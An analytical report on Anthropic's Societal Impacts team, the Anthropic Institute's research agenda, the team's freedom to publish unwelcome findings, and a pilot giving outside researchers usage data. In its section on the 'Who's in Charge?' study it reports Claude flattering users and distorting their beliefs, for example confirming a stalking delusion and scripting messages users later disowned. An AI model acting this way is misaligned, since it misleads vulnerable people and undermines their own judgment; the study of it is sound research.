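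Clark told Field that the dispute had not directly changed the research agenda, and that the idea of moving to such a role went back to November. If so, the Institute was not a response to the blacklisting. But the dispute had strengthened his belief that Anthropic was right to release more information, because it showed how much the public wanted a national conversation about AI.

Clark said he had "no concerns" when asked whether the company could afford long-term research while it was losing customers. He thinks businesses pay for products they trust, so safety research makes money for Anthropic as well as costing it. This is a sensible commercial reason to keep the Institute going, but it is strongest for research that reassures customers.

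The Institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power. The company reserves some for pretraining its most advanced models and divides up the rest each week according to "what seems most important". Clark did not expect conflicts, but research that needs a lot of computing power may have to compete with preparations for a product launch.

Societal Impacts can do much of its usual work cheaply. Running Clio on a million conversations costs about $490 at the rate the team estimated in 2024. Answering some of its harder questions would cost much more. For instance, isolating the effect of the relationship training on Claude's sycophancy would have required an extra model.

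### "AI systems in the wild"

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May. It has four parts: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development, which includes AI systems helping to build their successors. The Frontier Red Team will take up many of the questions about threats. Under "AI systems in the wild", Anthropic made it a core focus of Societal Impacts to understand how AI might alter the people and institutions that use it. The questions there include these:

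- When much of a population consults the same few models, how do its beliefs, writing and ways of solving problems change?
- How can researchers detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer to AI, and how can they prevent it?
- Which interfaces would make people more active? Anthropic's comparison is between televisions, which make people passive viewers, and computers, with which they can create things.
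- How much does a model's constitution influence its behaviour once the public is using it?
- What would allow people outside AI companies to study how others use AI?
- Which existing laws could apply to AI agents that run without human oversight? Anthropic suggests the naval law on abandoned ships as a model.

The team had a head start on several of these from its studies of Anthropic's engineers and of AI agents.

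The question about shared beliefs is much harder for the team to answer. Suppose everyone in Harrow Green, the invented village, began writing letters of complaint in the same style. Claude might be the cause, but so might another chatbot or a template from the parish council. Clio would show only that some villagers had asked Claude for help with letters. The team would also need letters from before chatbots existed and from villagers who never use them, which Anthropic's logs don't contain.

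Societal Impacts probably shares this part of the agenda with other teams. The question about abandoned ships seems to suit Botvinick's group better, since lawyers would be better placed to answer it than Ganguli's engineers. Economics has run experiments on how agents deal with one another, which the agenda puts under the same heading. In one, Claude bought, sold and negotiated for staff in the San Francisco office.

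The list also doesn't cover everything the team does. It contains no question about wellbeing, although the Institute had planned since March to study emotional dependence on AI, and the team surveyed users about their wellbeing that same month. By November, the team's mandate listed wellbeing first and left out the legal questions. Anthropic had said it expected to revise the agenda.

### An audience among the trustees

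Anthropic wrote the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Anthropic expected the Institute's research to become increasingly important to the Trust's work. This could matter a good deal to Societal Impacts, whose members otherwise depend on executives and busy colleagues to act on their findings.

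Anthropic did not explain in the agenda how findings would reach the trustees, or whether researchers could approach them without going through management. The economists may find it easiest to get the trustees' attention, because in July Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said Bernanke would help anticipate AI's effects on workers.

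*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share-offering documents, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Clark, one of the seven founders, belongs to the company that holds this share.

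### Where the team stood in late 2026

It is uncertain whether Societal Impacts was still part of the Institute by the end of 2026. The last clear evidence is from the spring, when Anthropic placed the team there at the launch and then gave it part of the agenda. The Institute was still operating in November, when Anthropic presented it on its home page. On the team's page that month, Anthropic described the research but didn't mention the Institute or name anyone in charge.

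The company's more formal documents contain little about how its research teams were reorganised. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explain how the Trust, founders and shareholders divide control of the board, which has no bearing on who manages a research team. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei used the 81,000 interviews to illustrate what people gain from AI, but wrote only that "we" had asked the questions, without naming a team. The company organised that report by five goals, such as sharing AI's benefits with everyone, not by team.

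If the March arrangement still holds, the team comes under Clark. It is not known whether Ganguli, who leads the team, reports to Clark directly or through someone else. Ganguli's monthly meetings with Kaplan do not answer this, because they began before the Institute existed and Ganguli may never have reported to Kaplan.

The team's new duty to improve Claude could mean that it has moved closer to the people who build the product. The duty would fit the Institute's role just as well, since Anthropic promised at the launch that the Institute's findings would inform how the whole company acts.

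## How free is the team to publish findings that hurt the company?

The team has been free enough to publish many findings that embarrass Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether it could publish findings that seriously harm the company, because no finding on record has clearly done that much harm.

Ganguli is confident that the team can publish findings that hurt the company. "We are going to tell the truth," he told Field in 2025. He thinks that telling the truth is right in itself, that the public deserves to know because the stakes are so high, and that honesty earns trust. He said the leadership had always given the team its full support, "no matter what". Other members said only that they had seen no tangible reason to worry so far.

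One reason to worry is that Anthropic has to approve the team's work. It also holds the data, so a researcher who resigned over a blocked paper could not take the evidence, and nobody outside could redo the study from scratch. Since Ganguli spoke, Anthropic has gained public shareholders, who may lose money when bad news about Claude comes out.

Anthropic was already under political pressure in 2025. President Trump had banned the federal government from buying "woke AI", and some months later Anthropic described its efforts to make Claude more politically middle-of-the-road. The company's opposition to a moratorium on state AI laws also angered David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Amodei then published a statement stressing where Anthropic agreed with the administration. Field thought a particularly unwelcome report could upset this balance, but the company was in court with the government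 three months later anyway.

### Does openness pay?

Clark's answer is that it does, because "people tend to buy trust", as he told Field in March 2026.

This makes sense for faults that Anthropic can fix. By the time the team revealed that the company's defences had missed a network of spammers, Anthropic had removed the accounts, so readers learned of the problem and the solution together. Even so, McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open about the company's shortcomings.

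Clark's argument gets weaker as the cost of publishing rises. Suppose that publishing a bad result would cost a company $10 million in lost sales, while hiding it would carry a one-in-five chance of a leak that costs $40 million, or $8 million on average. A company that cared only about money would publish if the trust it gained was worth more than $2 million. If publishing would cost $1 billion and a leak $2 billion, with the same chance of a leak, the trust would have to be worth more than $600 million.

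When Field asked what would happen if the Institute's research made Anthropic look bad, Clark said that the co-founders had similar values about public disclosure, that a public benefit corporation can pursue aims other than profit, and that he and Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important despite the bad publicity it might bring. The assurance that the most damaging findings will be published therefore depends on what a few people believe. The founders' voting power could protect them from shareholders who wanted a study buried, but it would also protect them if they chose to bury one. The company's legal status allows it to put the public first but does not oblige it to publish any particular study.

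Anthropic has sometimes made large sacrifices on principle. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits it with bold stands, some "at substantial cost", but finds other conduct deeply disappointing. In its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, the company put revenue at risk by refusing a customer's terms, which is different from publishing evidence against its own product.

### Claude and people's own judgment

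Probably the most damaging research Anthropic has published about Claude appeared in January 2026. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might "disempower" people by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

Suppose Tom, the lonely 22-year-old from Harrow Green, tells Claude that a friend has stopped replying to him. Claude could distort Tom's beliefs by agreeing that the friend is avoiding him on purpose, his values by telling him that self-respect matters more than the friendship, or his actions by writing an angry message that he sends and then regrets.

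The researchers could not see what users truly valued or what they did later, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They used Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| What Claude might distort | Mild cases | Severe cases | An example of a severe case |
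|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 60 | About 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that there is a government plot |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 70 | About 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude on ethics |
| Actions | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to Claude |

More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because it counts "mild" as a match for "moderate". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

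Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The 100 million figure is an illustration, not an estimate of Claude's traffic. The risk was much higher for some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

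The descriptions of the worst groups are more disturbing than the percentages. Claude told people who believed they were being stalked by intelligence agencies that this was "CONFIRMED". It wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait first. About 1 in 2,000 conversations showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, someone had apparently acted against their own values, and some of these people told Claude that the message they had sent "wasn't me".

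Sharma and colleagues also studied the trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rise continued for several months, so the new models probably do not explain all of it. The people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, if better models make fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback. The researchers could not separate these causes.

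People gave the risky conversations more thumbs up than average. Their ratings were lower when they seemed to have acted against their values, but still high when they had acted on false beliefs. A company that trained its model to win approval could therefore make the problem worse.

To find out whether this was happening, the researchers tested a preference model, a tool developers use in training chatbots to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and looked at which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. This suggests that training with the preference model neither caused the problem nor corrected it.

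### Who led the study, and how Anthropic presented it

Societal Impacts did not lead this research. Mrinank Sharma ran the project, did all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had led the Safeguards Research Team since it was formed in early 2025. McCain helped with the technical work, and two researchers from outside Anthropic, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, supervised. Sharma thanked Ganguli, Durmus, Handa, Huang, Stern and Tamkin for comments.

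The study is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will publish unwelcome findings, but only indirect evidence about Ganguli's team, which built the tool and advised. When Sharma resigned in February, he wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He complained in general terms and did not accuse anyone of blocking research, and his own most critical paper had come out only weeks before.

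In its article about the study, Anthropic reported the rates, the rising trend and the users' approval. It also admitted that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges, so they may miss harm that builds up over time. But it mentioned neither the release of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 just before the sharpest rise nor the test of the preference model. Both are in the paper, which the article links to, so the company did not hide them. Still, someone who read only the article would have had less reason to ask whether the new models or their training had contributed.

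The company can also omit unfavourable results when it addresses a wider audience. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei promises "an honest accounting of our work" but leaves out the fears that people expressed in the 81,000 interviews. The team had published those fears in as much detail as people's hopes.

Some studies contain both awkward and flattering findings for Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior jobs made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, which is uncomfortable news for young engineers. It also reported that staff with AI agents wrote more code and closed more sales per person, which potential customers may well find attractive. The economics team published the paper ten days before Anthropic filed its share-offering documents.

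### Why the published record isn't enough

Publishing some findings that hurt the company doesn't show that a team is free to publish all of them. Suppose a baker posts a notice every Saturday listing what went wrong that week, such as burnt loaves or a late delivery. Her customers would have reason to think her honest, but they couldn't tell from the notices whether she had left out something worse, such as mice, unless someone inspected the kitchen.

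Anthropic's record has the same gap. Outsiders can't tell whether fifteen published studies that reflect badly on Claude are all the company had, or whether it had twenty and withheld the five worst. More published criticism makes it less likely that Anthropic hides everything unpleasant, but it is weak evidence of how the company would handle a rare finding that could do it serious harm.

Damaging findings can also go unreported without anyone refusing to publish them. Researchers may guess that a question would cause trouble and choose another, or they may soften a draft before showing it to a manager, and they might not notice they are doing it. Because the team mostly picks its own projects, this caution could matter more than an executive's veto.

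Anthropic could reduce the doubt by announcing studies when they begin, as medical researchers do by registering clinical trials. People would then notice if a study was never published. Former employees can also help, but the only member known to have left Societal Impacts moved to another team at the company. The remaining option is to let outsiders study the data, which Anthropic tried in 2026.

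### Three outside groups

Anthropic published the results of this pilot on 26 August. It had invited Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Each chose its own questions, and Societal Impacts ran its tool on about 250,000 conversations for each group. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work on only four grounds:

- users' privacy
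- information that could help people break its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

The groups were otherwise free to publish, even if the findings were inconvenient for the company. Their rights are clearer than any the team itself is known to have, since the team's freedom to publish depends on approval and the leadership's goodwill.

A company could abuse the first ground by calling an embarrassing result a privacy problem. Anthropic ruled this out in its document on privacy risks. For example, a finding that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners would count as a research result, not a privacy harm. The third ground is the loosest, because a company can consider almost anything about its business confidential.

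| Group | Subject | Product | Categories altered or removed | Full results by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people and Claude work together | Claude.ai | 1.9% | Published |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Claude.ai | 3.3%, plus all answers to one badly worded question | Unfinished |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | Claude Code | 1.8% | Unfinished |

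The altered or removed categories covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and removed only descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers its reason each time. Removing those descriptions is a sensible precaution, but they might have been the best evidence of how the safeguards fail. The researchers had to rely on the company's account of what they contained.

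The privacy audit by Imperial College London could not show whether Anthropic had held back too much. The auditors were testing whether it had released too much, and they worked from the data it was about to publish, with the removals already made.

The pilot, which started in February 2026, was slow because of all the checks. Each group wrote a proposal and revised its questions with the team before and after a trial on WildChat. The legal, privacy and manual reviews followed. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send a draft, and Anthropic asked them to correct some of their descriptions of its methods.

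### What the groups found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest results. The Stanford researchers classified conversations by how much was at stake, from private notes to legal filings. Of the conversations that involved a task, 56% were at least "consequential", meaning the work affected other people, was hard to undo or could be costly for an organisation.

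Anthropic wrote in its summary that over half of Claude conversations were like this. That is too high, because the 56% figure excludes the third of conversations that involved no task. The share of all conversations is about 37% (0.66 × 56%).

In 72% of conversations, people led the work and Claude assisted. Claude did all or most of the work in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about making presentations. Half of all conversations involved a difficulty, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues attributed 39% of these difficulties to Claude alone, 19% to the user alone and 42% to both.

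In Shao and colleagues' most worrying result, people substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential tasks but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they more often just asked for an explanation. In their results section, they interpret this as people examining the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they suggest that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The data fit both readings, and only the conversations could show which is right.

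In the Oxford group's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm and more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These results do not show that Claude's warmth improved anyone's mood, since cheerful people may get warmer replies.

Early results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR compared how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. It had used a similar ratio before, and *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) follows Anthropic's own productivity research in defining the measure.

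METR checked the guesses against known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the guesses are accurate. If Claude's guess were exactly double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, but the time savings would look twice as large as they were. Comparisons between models would still be valid as long as the exaggeration stayed the same.

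### How much independence the pilot gave

The groups were free to choose their questions and draw their own conclusions. A Stanford grant paid for the work of Shao and colleagues, who state that the findings are theirs alone. Anthropic also released the data each group received, so other researchers can check the analysis or reach different conclusions.

Shao and colleagues had much less freedom to check the data. They could not run the tool or read a single Claude conversation, and Claude had done the labelling. They tested each of their questions on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's labels matched their own only 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote the instructions until Claude got all ten right. This shows only that the instructions worked on the examples used to revise them. Even ten correct answers out of ten on new conversations would not rule out a true accuracy as low as 74%,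 because a labeller with that accuracy would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

Anthropic also chose who took part. It wanted expertise it lacked, and it picked groups it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough first attempt. This is reasonable for a pilot, but a permanent programme would be more convincing if someone else selected the researchers.

The pilot also left out all data from business and API customers. Losing those customers would hurt Anthropic badly, so a very damaging finding may well be in the data that no outsider has seen. None of the results so far seems likely to do the company much harm, so the promise to let outsiders publish inconvenient findings has not been seriously tested either.

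### OpenAI and the other rivals

OpenAI also publishes research on how people use its products. Sharma and colleagues cite two of its studies from 2025, one on what people use ChatGPT for and one on emotional wellbeing, done with the MIT Media Lab. The second included a randomised trial, which the Societal Impacts team's own wellbeing study lacked. In that respect, OpenAI had better evidence on a sensitive question and had it earlier.

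WIRED reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research, such as how many jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a message to colleagues that the economic research team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm.

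Cunningham joined METR, which later became one of Anthropic's three partners. Hitzig, who co-wrote the study of ChatGPT use with Cunningham, also left OpenAI to join one of the three partners, but did not leave over research.

If a company blocked its researchers' work, outsiders would expect to see departures like these. Nobody is known to have left Ganguli's team for that reason, but this is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour. The team had just nine members at the last count, and people with valuable shares have a strong reason to stay and say nothing.

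Field's claim that no big competitor has a direct equivalent to the team is true in a narrow sense. OpenAI has studied the same subjects, including jobs, everyday use and wellbeing, but apparently without one team responsible for all of them. Its AGI Readiness team, which considered how prepared the world was for very capable AI, was closer to an equivalent, but Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding it and moving its economic researchers elsewhere in the company. Field's claim is harder to check for Meta and the others, because a company can employ people to do this work without giving them a team. The claim is also a year old, and Anthropic has since moved its economic research out of Societal Impacts.

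The pilot is a clearer difference between the companies. Anthropic believes it was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Outsiders also worked on OpenAI's wellbeing research, but jointly with the company's staff.
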